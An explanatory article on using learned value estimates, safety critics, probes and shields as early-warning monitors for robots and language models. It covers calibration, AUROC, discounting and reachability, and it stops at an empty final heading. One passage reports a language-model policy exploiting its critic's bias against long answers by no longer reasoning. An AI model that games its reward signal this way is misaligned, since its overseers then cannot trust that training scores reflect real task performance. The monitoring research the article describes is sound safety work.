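# Using a Model's Own Value Estimates as an Early Warning of Unsafe Outcomes

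## What is a value estimate, and how could it raise an alarm?

A value estimate is a learning system's forecast of how well things will go from its present situation onward. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The forecast is ordinarily used in training, to help work out which choices turned out better than expected. Some researchers also want to use it as an alarm. If a robot or a language model continually forecasts its own success, an operator could watch that forecast during operation and step in when it falls. Hospitals already use similar alarms, based on scores that predict which patients will deteriorate.

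### The basic concepts

Suppose a robot has to carry a glass of water across a room and set it on a table. The robot is the agent. Its state is its situation at a given moment, including where it stands, how firmly it grips the glass, and where the chairs are. An action is a single move, such as a step forward or a tighter grip, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. After every action, the robot receives a reward, a number its designers have defined. In this example, the reward is 1 when the glass stands intact on the table and 0 otherwise.

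The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps away is worth about 0.86 now. The value function V(s) is the average return the agent would collect if it started in state s and kept to its policy from there. The policy is part of the definition, so a clumsy robot has a lower value than a steady one standing on the same spot with the same glass.

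Outside small problems, nobody can compute the value function exactly, so the system has to learn an approximation. The critic is the learned component that produces these estimates.

For the glass, with γ = 1, the return is 1 if it arrives and 0 if it breaks, so the average return is the probability of success, and one minus the value is the predicted probability of failure. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses the same fact for language models that solve mathematics problems. A critic trained on final correctness, without discounting, approximates the probability that a half-written answer will end up correct. The same terms apply to text with little change. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2023) treats the prompt plus the response so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

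The simple reading fails once the reward includes anything else. If the designers also subtract 0.01 for every second the robot takes, an operator who sees only a low value cannot tell whether the glass is about to fall or the robot just faces a long detour around the sofa.

### The simplest alarm

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.95 when the robot sets off, meaning a 5% predicted chance of failure. Halfway across, the robot's elbow brushes a chair, the glass tilts in the gripper, and the estimate drops to 0.60. The predicted chance of failure is now 40%, although the reward is still 0 because nothing has broken yet. If the operator has set a threshold of 20% for predicted failure, a runtime monitor (a component that watches a system in operation and can warn, pause or stop it) halts the robot.

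Working systems follow this pattern. *SAFE* (2025) is a failure detector for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. When its score exceeds the threshold, it raises a flag, and the robot aborts the task or a human takes over. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) stop a robot when one minus its predicted success exceeds a threshold. Both systems set the threshold for each stage of a run from the scores of successful runs at that stage.

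### Where the estimate comes from

The most obvious source of value estimates is the critic already used in training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares the reward of each attempt with what the critic expected and strengthens the actions that beat the expectation. For a language model, this takes a lot of memory and compute. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models that typically have to be held in memory at once: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference copy of the policy, and a reward model that grades the outputs. According to Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, the critic roughly doubles memory use and the compute needed for optimization.

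Many developers have therefore dropped the value network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this frees close to half of the run's memory without reducing performance. Li and colleagues note that recent reasoning and agentic language models train without a value network. The group average cannot replace a value network in an alarm, because it exists only after several attempts at the same prompt have been finished and graded.

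Even a model trained with a critic is usually deployed without it. Liu and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers deploy the policy and either don't save the critic or don't release it, and Li and colleagues described the same practice three years later. The practice is a habit with no technical reason behind it. When Liu and colleagues kept the critic and used it to guide word choice, their success rate at giving a text a desired sentiment rose by 30 percentage points over the same policy alone, so the critic held information that was still useful after training.

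A second possibility is a safety critic, which is trained to predict failure instead of reward. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic that estimates the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to failure. A robot could use it to compare a step to the left with a step to the right before taking either. The only supervision is a yes-or-no label on states, such as "the object has been dropped", from which the critic learns how likely earlier states and actions are to lead to failure. The researchers first let the agent fail in a setting where failures did little harm, then used the critic to reject actions above a risk threshold while the agent learned a new task. A runtime component that replaces or forbids actions in this way is called a shield. A safety critic is available at deployment only if someone has trained one, and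 training requires examples of failure, which a robot that has never dropped a glass can't provide.

The remaining source is a value probe, a small predictor fitted to the policy's activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Choi and colleagues fitted a linear regression to a language model's activations and measures of its uncertainty about each token. On mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, it predicted average success about as well as a separate critic the size of the policy, and often better. But it would make a poor alarm because it is trained to predict the average reward of *other* responses to the same prompt. It therefore measures how hard the prompt is for the model, not whether the present attempt has gone wrong. An alarm needs a probe trained to predict the outcome of the run it monitors. *SAFE* trains such a probe, with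 one or two layers on top of a robot policy's activations, on whole runs labeled as successes or failures.

For most language models in use, the probe is the realistic option. Anyone with access to a model's activations can fit a probe after training, even if the model never had a critic. Customers who can use the model only through a company's interface usually cannot fit one.

### A thousand runs with the glass

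How good such an alarm is depends on the measure, and different measures can give very different results. As an invented example, suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips, and halfway through each trip a predictor gives one of four forecasts.

| Predicted failure | Runs | Glass arrived | Glass broke | Of these, broke within one second of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 686 | 14 | 1 |
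| 10% | 140 | 126 | 14 | 2 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| 70% | 60 | 18 | 42 | 21 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 30 |

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event. The invented predictor meets this standard in every row. Of the 140 runs with a forecast of 10%, 14 ended in a breakage, and of the 60 runs with a forecast of 70%, 42 did.

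If the alarm fires whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeds 20%, it goes off in the 160 runs with forecasts of 30% or 70%, and the glass breaks in 72 of them. Sensitivity, the share of failures that the alarm catches, is 72 out of 100, or 72%. Specificity, the share of runs without a failure in which the alarm stays silent, is 812 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms followed by a failure, is 72 out of 160, or 45%. More than half of the alarms are false, even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated and the specificity is 90%. Increasing the threshold to 50% raises the positive predictive value to 70% but cuts sensitivity to 42%.

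Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are genuine. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider it more relevant than sensitivity and specificity to the person who has to act, because those two measures take the outcome as given, and nobody knows the outcome when the alarm sounds. Positive predictive value also depends on the failure rate. If only 10 glasses in 1,000 broke, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 7% of alarms would be genuine.

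Lead time is the time between the alarm and the event it warns of. Of the 72 breakages that the alarm catches at the 20% threshold, 27 happen within a second of the alarm. If the robot needs a second to put the glass down safely, the alarm comes early enough for only 45 of the 100 breakages.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in 78,120 of them, counting ties as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

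A predictor can have a high AUROC without detecting anything about the run in progress. If some trips use a heavy tumbler and others a thin wine glass, a predictor that only identifies the wine glass will rank failures above successes. Within-task AUROC removes this advantage by comparing only failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. The two measures can differ greatly. After the first 256 tokens of an answer, the mathematics critic of Li and colleagues had an overall AUROC of 0.958, largely because it identified hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC started near chance and reached 0.84 only once 4,096 tokens were visible.

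Calibration can be just as misleading. A predictor that outputs 10%, the average failure rate, on every run is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 100 of the 1,000 runs ended in a breakage. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues make this point for constant forecasts in general. But the predictor is useless as an alarm, because it either never fires (at a threshold of 20%, for example) or fires on every trip (at 5%), in which case 90% of its alarms are false. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a breakage, 0 for an arrival). It separates this predictor from the one in the table because it rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. The constant predictor scores 0.09 and the one in the table scores 0.06, where lower is better.

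A predictor can also have the opposite fault of ranking cases well but giving the wrong probabilities. If every forecast in the table were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.87, but an alarm set at 20% would never sound because the highest forecast would be 7%. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues described a real case with two models of cardiovascular risk, whose AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776. At the same 20% threshold, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the second 206, because the second overestimated the risk. Critics for language models have this fault too. Li and colleagues saved nine versions of the critic during one training run, and the best cut-off between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be. Anyone who builds an alarm on such a critic has to reset the threshold for each version.

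### The hope and the main doubt

A value-based alarm can warn of a failure before it happens. A detector for broken glass responds only after the glass breaks, whereas a value estimate can fall while the glass is tilting and there is still time to act. Designers also don't have to list in advance every act that might be dangerous, which they tend to do badly. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that people can easily recognize a robot that has fallen over but find it hard to specify all the conditions that lead to a fall. Their safety critic learns those conditions from the failures people can recognize. Someone still has to specify what counts as a failure, but that list is much shorter than a list of every dangerous act.

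Value estimates also need little extra computation, at least when they come from a probe. Running the model already produces the activations that the probe uses, and Choi and colleagues describe the computation needed to update their probe as negligible. Other ways of checking a robot, such as sampling several candidate actions at each step or querying a second large model about the scene, add delays that are a problem for a moving machine.

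The main doubt is that the forecast may share the policy's mistakes. Suppose the robot mistakes a glass door for an open doorway. A probe that reads the same activations receives the same error as input, and may well keep forecasting success until the collision. A reward critic is also limited by the reward it learned from. If the designers forgot to penalize scratches on the floor, scratching the floor won't lower the estimate. A separate safety critic avoids this reward problem to the extent that its failure labels are better than the reward, but it still learns only from the failures included in its training.

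There is some direct evidence that training can distort a model's internal forecast in ways unrelated to the task. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) identified a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, that tracks whether the model is on course to reach its goal. The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over other words. The chosen word had the highest value among the options in 21% of trials before this training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The training also affected programming. When told to use their preferred word in variable names, which have no bearing on whether a program works, the trained models wrote fewer comments and shorter code. Pushing the activations towards high value had produced the same change. The shift is moderate and the model is small, so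 the experiment shows that this kind of distortion can happen, but not how common it is in larger systems.

Li and colleagues found that their critic tended to give longer answers lower scores, even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43). When they used the raw score as the reward, the policy learned to exploit this and stopped reasoning. An alarm that plays no part in training would not push the policy to stop reasoning, but the score would still be biased, and long correct answers would set off more false alarms than short ones.

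## How does a critic learn to predict failure?

A critic must learn to estimate the probability of failure at each step, such as the chance that a tilting glass will break, from training data that show only whether each run ended well or badly. Many steps can lie between a mistake and the breakage it causes. The usual solution is to compute the risk of the present state from the forecast risk of the states that may come next, so people only have to label the failures themselves.

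### The safety critic's equation

The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues follows the rule

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s. The label I(s) is 1 if the state is itself a failure and 0 if it isn't. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. E is the average over possible next states and actions, which can vary because the same action can lead to different states, as on a slippery floor, and because policies often choose partly at random. The discount factor γ makes distant failures count for less, as it did for distant rewards.

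In a failure state, I(s) is 1, so the factor 1 − I(s) makes the rest of the formula zero and the risk is 1. In any other state, I(s) is 0 and the risk is γ times the average risk one step later. A failure ends the run, so each run has at most one failure and the estimate can't rise above 1.

This example uses five states of the robot with the glass. Its policy has settled on one action in each state, so one number per state is enough. When the robot is carrying the glass steadily, it reaches the table 80% of the time and bumps into a chair 20% of the time. After a bump, it recovers and reaches the table half the time, and the glass starts to tilt the other half. A tilting glass breaks 80% of the time.

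| State | What happens next | Risk, γ = 1 | Risk, γ = 0.9 | Risk, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% on the table, 20% bumped | 0.08 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Bumped | 50% on the table, 50% tilting | 0.40 | 0.324 | 0.196 |
| Tilting | 20% on the table, 80% broken | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Broken | The run ends | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On the table | The run ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation works backwards from the broken state. Every estimate starts at 0, and each pass applies the equation to all five states at once, with γ = 0.9. The first pass changes only the broken state, to 1. The second gives the tilting state 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. The third gives the bumped state 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.324, and the fourth gives the steady state 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.324 = 0.058. A fifth pass changes nothing, so the estimates have settled.

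### Learning from the next forecast

The critic has to learn from recorded runs because a real robot's transition probabilities aren't known in advance. The obvious method, Monte Carlo learning, is to wait until a run ends and then move every estimate made along the way towards the outcome, which is 1 if the glass broke and 0 if it arrived. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the estimate for the next state without waiting for the run to end, and uses the real outcome only at the last step.

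The same run can move the two methods' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose γ is 1, the estimates already match the values in the table, and each update closes 10% of the gap to its target. The robot bumps into a chair, recovers, and puts the glass on the table. Monte Carlo learning records a success and lowers the estimate for the steady state from 0.08 to 0.072. Temporal-difference learning moves that estimate towards 0.40, the risk of the bumped state, raising it to 0.112. In effect, it treats the near miss as evidence of danger. The four runs in five that go straight to the table lower the estimate again, and over many runs it stays around 0.08.

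Temporal-difference targets also vary less than Monte Carlo targets. For the steady state, a Monte Carlo target is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.074, while a temporal-difference target is either 0 or 0.40, with a variance of 0.026. The critic therefore needs fewer runs to reach the same precision, which matters a lot when breakages are rare. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that temporal-difference learning converges in special cases. He also argued that for most real prediction problems it needs less memory and less peak computation than conventional methods and predicts more accurately.

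The advantage depends on the next estimate being roughly right. Early in training it usually isn't, and the error spreads backwards through the chain. Srinivasan and colleagues and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues both compute the targets with an older copy of the network, refreshed from time to time, so that the targets don't shift with every update. Information also travels back slowly. The five-state example needed four passes to carry the breakage back to the start, and a run of 500 steps could need hundreds. Multi-step methods compromise by following the recorded run for a number of steps before switching to the critic's estimate.

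### What discounting does to the number

One reason to discount is that the equation may otherwise have more than one solution. For a robot that stands still in a safe place forever, the equation without a discount only requires its risk to equal its risk one step later, which is true of any number. With γ = 0.9, the risk must equal 0.9 times itself, so it must be 0. Srinivasan and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is to limit how far back the failure signal travels.

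Discounting lowers the estimate for failures that are further away, so the estimate can't be read directly as a probability. A failure that is certain to happen k steps from now gets an estimate of γ to the power k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a failure 100 steps away, that is about 0.37. An operator who reads this as a probability will conclude that the glass will probably survive, even though it is certain to break. A 37% chance of breaking on the next step produces almost the same estimate, so the operator can't tell from the estimate alone which situation the robot is in.

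Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. The episode therefore has a probability of 1 − γ of being stopped at each step, and the discounted risk is exactly the probability that the failure happens before this random stop. The stop comes after 100 steps on average with γ = 0.99, and after a little over three with γ = 0.7. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of interpretation for the opposite event, a safe arrival, and adds that discounting doesn't change which states have a value above zero. A discounted safety critic with perfect estimates can therefore assign a small risk to a distant danger, but not a risk of zero.

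Discounting can hide a failure that is only a few steps away. Srinivasan and colleagues used a default safety discount of 0.7 and a risk threshold of 0.1. At those settings, a failure that is certain to happen in six steps has an estimate of 0.12, which is above the threshold, but at seven steps the estimate drops to 0.08 and passes as safe. Their simulated four-legged robot ran for up to 500 steps at a time, so the critic's warning covered roughly 1% of a full-length run. They also proved that a policy filtered by the critic stays below the threshold, but the proof limits only the discounted probability of failure, so the probability of eventually failing can be much higher.

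Such a short view may be enough for rejecting single actions, which was its purpose there. It is a serious limit for an alarm that a person has to respond to, because the discount limits how far ahead the alarm can warn. At a threshold of 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen triggers the alarm 6 steps ahead with γ = 0.7, 21 steps with γ = 0.9, and 229 steps with γ = 0.99. Failures that are only likely trigger it later.

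If every run has a fixed end, the designers can set the discount factor γ to 1, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do, so that the estimate is the probability of failure. Otherwise, they can compare the critic's outputs with observed failures and convert each output into the corresponding failure rate. This makes the estimates correct on average, but it can't distinguish a likely failure in the distant future from an unlikely one in the near future if the critic's output is the same for both.

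### Whose failure does the number predict?

The policy chooses the action a′ in the equation, so the critic predicts failure assuming this policy stays in control. To estimate how low the risk could be if the best possible policy took over, the critic has to replace the average over the policy's next actions with the minimum over all available actions.

Suppose the robot comes to a fork. The left corridor leads safely to the table. The right one ends in a staircase and is too narrow to turn around in, so a robot that enters it always loses its glass. The policy wrongly turns right 30% of the time. Its risk at the fork is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while the best-case risk is 0, because a policy that always turns left avoids the stairs.

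| Situation | Risk under the current policy | Lowest risk any policy could reach |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 0.3 | 0 |
| On a wet floor where every policy drops the glass 30% of the time | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| In the left corridor | 0 | 0 |
| In the right corridor | 1 | 1 |

The risk under the current policy should trigger the warning. It is already 0.3 at the fork, where an operator can still step in and save the glass. An alarm based on the best-case risk would go off only in the right corridor, where no action can save the glass. Such a state is called a dead-end, and researchers have looked for medical dead-ends in hospital patients' records. A best-case risk close to 1 is a signal to limit the damage, for instance by clearing people from the foot of the stairs.

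The best-case risk is still useful alongside the policy risk because it shows whether intervening can help. The fork and the wet floor both have a policy risk of 0.3, but changing course helps only at the fork. The best-case risk depends, however, on which actions count as available. If a person can reach into the corridor and take the glass out of the gripper, the state is a dead-end only for the robot acting alone.

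In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) describe the relation in terms of sets. The states from which a given policy stays safe are a subset of those from which some policy could stay safe. The fork belongs only to the larger set. The larger set is harder to learn because the critic needs good estimates for actions the current policy rarely takes, and taking the minimum over actions tends to select those whose risk the critic underestimates.

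Even a critic meant for the current policy can end up estimating the risk of a different one. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that their training data include the agent's clumsy behavior from early in training. A cautious step in those data looks dangerous because reckless ones came after it. They therefore trained the critic on fresh runs, in which the agent already filtered out actions that the critic rated as too risky. When computing the targets, however, their implementation draws the next action from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. The resulting estimate combines situations from the filtered policy with next actions from the unfiltered one. Anyone who reuses such a critic as an alarm should check it against runs of the policy in operation.

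### The worst margin ahead

All of these estimates are probabilities, discounted or not. Control engineers often want to know instead how close the system will come to failure at its worst future moment. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy et al., 2019) shows how to estimate this with reinforcement learning. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can reach or avoid.

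The method starts from a safety margin g(s), a number that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. For a robot in a furnished room, the margin could be the distance in centimeters to the nearest furniture, with a negative value assigned on contact. The reachability value is the smallest margin over the entire future if the robot acts as well as it can. A value of 12 means the robot can stay at least 12 centimeters from the furniture forever, and a negative value means it cannot avoid a collision.

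Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, which can hide an accident. Suppose one run has margins of 50, 50, −1 and 50, and another has 20 at every step. The first has the larger sum even though the robot hit something. The minimum, −1 against 20, ranks them correctly. (The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues avoids the problem in another way, by ending the sum at the first failure.)

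As Hsu and colleagues restate it, the learning rule of Fisac and colleagues amounts to

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin still to come, and the maximum over actions a makes this a best-case value. The discount γ again gives the equation a single solution. Without it, the equation for a robot standing still 3 centimeters from a table would be V = min(3, V), which is true for any value up to 3, including −5. With any γ below 1, the only solution is 3.

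Discounting can do more harm here than it does to a probability. Suppose a robot's brakes have failed and it is sliding towards a wall. Its margin is 4, 3, 2 and 1 at successive steps, then −1 on contact, where it stays. The true value is −1 throughout because the collision is certain. With γ = 0.9, the rule gives −0.80 one step before contact, −0.52 two steps before, −0.17 three steps before and +0.25 four steps before. The positive value classifies the robot as safe even though it will crash. With γ = 0.99, all four values are negative, so the classification is correct. Practitioners therefore raise γ towards 1 during training. Hsu and colleagues prove that their version, which also includes a goal the robot has to reach, errs only on the side of caution, and they note that the earlier safety-only rule has no such guarantee. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost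 Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted formulations become learnable only by changing what the reachability value means.

This approach needs more information in advance than a safety critic does. Srinivasan and colleagues needed only a yes-or-no label, but here somebody has to supply a margin for every state. Hsu and colleagues calculate it in a simple example from the known positions and sizes of the obstacles. For the robot with the glass, the angle of tilt might work. For a language model editing a company's files, there is no obvious way to measure how close a state is to disaster. Where a margin does exist, it makes the data more informative, because the critic can learn something from a run that passes a chair with 2 centimeters to spare, even though nothing broke.

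Hsu and colleagues put the limit of exact grid methods at about five continuous state variables, but learned methods have handled larger systems. Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They learned to estimate the worst future safety signal under one given policy, so their value can serve as a warning about that policy as well as a test for dead-ends.

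Their experiments also show how much warning time a critic can lose when information travels slowly. They disturbed the robot at the start of each run and measured how much of the available warning time each critic used. On flat ground in simulation, a critic trained with the one-step discounted rule used 22% of it and rated as safe 49% of the states that led to a fall. A multi-step critic, set to follow the recorded run for a nominal average of 100 steps before relying on its own estimate, used 99.98% of the warning time and misjudged 0.2% of those states. A critic that always warned would score perfectly on both measures, but the multi-step critic wasn't simply doing that, because it also predicted the size of the margin far better, with a mean squared error of 0.09 against 1.04.

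On the physical robot, the multi-step critic used 81% of the warning time after a push, compared with 62% for the one-step critic. When the researchers threw balls at the robot, the multi-step critic used 74% and the one-step critic 14%. A critic with an average horizon of two steps did slightly better on pushes, at 84%. Chen and colleagues suspect that noise in the robot's sensors makes the distant future too unpredictable to learn from, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls precisely. They recommend choosing a horizon that matches the usual time between the first sign of trouble and the failure.

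### The best forecast is the policy's value

Designers need a way to compare different methods of training a predictor. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues proposed a score for forecasts made during a run, and proved that the predictor with the best possible score is the policy's own value function.

The sequential Brier score of a predictor f at step t is

BS(f, t) = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²]

Here hₜ is the history of the run up to step t, including what the robot has observed and done, and f(hₜ) is the predicted probability of success. Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E averages over runs of the policy. This is the Brier score from the thousand trips with the glass, but computed separately at each stage of a run. A forecast of 0.6 halfway through a run that later fails gets a score of 0.36.

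The proof is short. Take all the runs that share the same history, and let p be the fraction of them that succeed. A forecast of f costs (1 − f)² in the successful runs and f² in the failed ones, so its average cost is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the forecast f, the average squared error is smallest when f equals p, which makes (f − p)² zero. This is true for every history, so forecasting p each time minimizes the average error over all histories. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, p is also the policy's value at that point. In the bumped state, where 60% of runs succeed, the average squared error is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.33 for a forecast of 0.9.

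The theorem covers any total reward. In general, the best predictor of that total is the reward collected so far plus the expected reward still to come.

The result rests on the old fact that the mean minimizes squared error, and it is useful because it connects two fields. If a calibrated forecast of success and a value function are the same thing, then methods for learning values, including temporal-difference learning, are also methods for calibration. The result also explains why a policy's confidence in its next action can't substitute for a forecast of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues construct a case in which the policy chooses between two final actions with equal probability. Its confidence in either action is 50%, but every run succeeds because the choice doesn't affect the outcome. A predictor has to learn this from the outcomes of whole runs.

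The theorem concerns the best possible predictor and doesn't establish how close a trained network will come to it. The researchers trained on between 210 and 450 runs per dataset, and with so few examples a network can fit those runs but little else. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one training method over another. Monte Carlo learning with a squared error directly minimizes the score on the recorded runs, whereas temporal-difference learning reduces the gaps between successive forecasts, which can agree with one another even when they are all wrong.

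Experimental evidence is mixed on whether temporal-difference training works better than training on the outcomes of whole runs. Temporal-difference training usually improved the score in Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' robot data, but Chen and colleagues' one-step critic did far worse than one trained on whole-run outcomes. Training time may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues stopped after 2,000 updates, which gives a one-step method little time to pass information about a failure back to the early steps of a long run. The two groups also predicted different quantities, so their results are only loosely comparable.

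A discounted critic is trained to predict a different quantity from the undiscounted value function in the theorem. If a failure is certain to occur in 100 steps and the critic assigns it a risk of 0.37, its squared error is about 0.40. The undiscounted value function would assign a risk of 1, for an error of zero.

A good score can also mean little when failures are rare. If one run in a thousand fails, a predictor that always forecasts a 0.1% risk scores about 0.001, and a perfect predictor scores 0. The difference looks negligible, even though the perfect predictor catches every failure and the constant one catches none. Anyone who wants an alarm for rare accidents has to measure sensitivity and false alarms separately.

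Even the ideal predictor can use only the information in the history, so it can't foresee a collision with a glass door that the robot's camera can't distinguish from an open doorway. Its forecasts also apply only to the conditions in which the runs were recorded. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that a predictor trained in one robot environment had an AUROC of 0.54 in another, barely better than guessing.

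## Can a critic's warnings keep a learning agent out of danger?

The most direct way to use a forecast of failure is to let it trigger a shield, which blocks dangerous actions. Researchers have tested learned shields mainly on agents still in training, because such agents try many bad actions and their accidents are easy to count. Critics reduced accidents in these tests, sometimes by half or more, but rarely prevented all of them. Shields built from a formal model can prevent all accidents if the model is correct.

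### Shields built from a formal model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed a shield before the agent took its first action. This required a safety rule, written in a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, and an abstraction, which is a simplified description of everything the environment might do. One example is a 100-liter hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds.

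The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always behaves in the worst way the abstraction allows. It finds every state from which the controller can follow the rule forever, then permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters.

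Such a shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if that action is unsafe. Replacement also works on a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. The shielded agents kept to their safety rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. Shielding usually sped up learning, though some shielded robots in one grid world settled on a longer path than necessary.

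The researchers proved that the shield never lets the agent break the rule and always leaves it at least one permitted action, as long as the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 liters per second, the proof would not apply, and opening the valve at 93 liters could flood the tank.

A learned critic needs no abstraction, so it can be used for tasks where nobody can write one, such as a robot hand turning a cube. But a critic has to learn from failures that have already happened, so it can't prevent the very first overflow as the tank's shield can. It also only estimates whether an action is safe, and at times it may not rate any action as safe enough.

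### Turning back early

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do the task and another, the reset policy, to return the agent to its starting position. They used the reset policy's value as a warning. If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the probability of getting back. The system checks the value before every task action. If it is below a threshold, the system drops the action and the reset policy takes over.

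This design needs no failure labels because it treats whatever the agent can undo as safe. That makes sense for a simulated runner near a cliff, but less so when the task itself is irreversible, such as gluing two parts together. In one grid world with two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it could not leave.

The researchers counted hard resets, in which someone would have to put the agent back by hand. Compared with ordinary training, their method needed half as many on a puck-pushing task and about a tenth as many for the runner on the cliff. The puck task took somewhat longer to learn but ended with the same reward, and the runner's final reward was substantially higher. These comparisons overstate the alarm's benefit because ordinary training resets the agent after every attempt, even when nothing has gone wrong, so part of the reduction comes from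 automating routine resets.

Changing only the threshold better isolates the effect of the warning. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. On the puck task, a stricter threshold cut hard resets by 33% with almost the same reward. The warning also depended on several critics. With only one, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets, so the researchers normally used 20. All of these experiments were in simulation.

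### Rejecting risky actions

Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic removed the need for a reset policy. At each step, their system samples several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest according to their probability under the policy. It also penalizes the policy during training for proposing risky actions, so the results reflect the combined effect of the filter and the penalty.

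They tested it on three simulated tasks, each a harder or altered version of one the agent had practiced:

- A point-like agent had to reach a goal, either across a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. It fell in about 1% of the time during learning.
- A four-legged robot had to speed up from 0.3 to 0.4 meters per second. It fell about 5% of the time, and the same learning algorithm without a safety critic fell about three times as often.
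- A five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often than any comparison method did, but the algorithm without a critic performed the rotation better.

The comparison also included four earlier safe-learning methods, such as optimizing for the worst case and adding the estimated risk to the reward as a penalty. In the lava task, the threshold controlled how cautious the agent was. The agent took the detour at 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

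The proof that the filtered policy stays below the threshold rests on four assumptions. The critic must be perfect on every state and action in its training data. That data must cover everything the agent encounters in the new task. Any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. Every non-failure state must offer an action with some chance of leading to another non-failure state. This last assumption is too weak, because a state in which every action breaks the glass 99% of the time satisfies it, yet no action there would pass a threshold of 10%.

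### Handing control to a recovery policy

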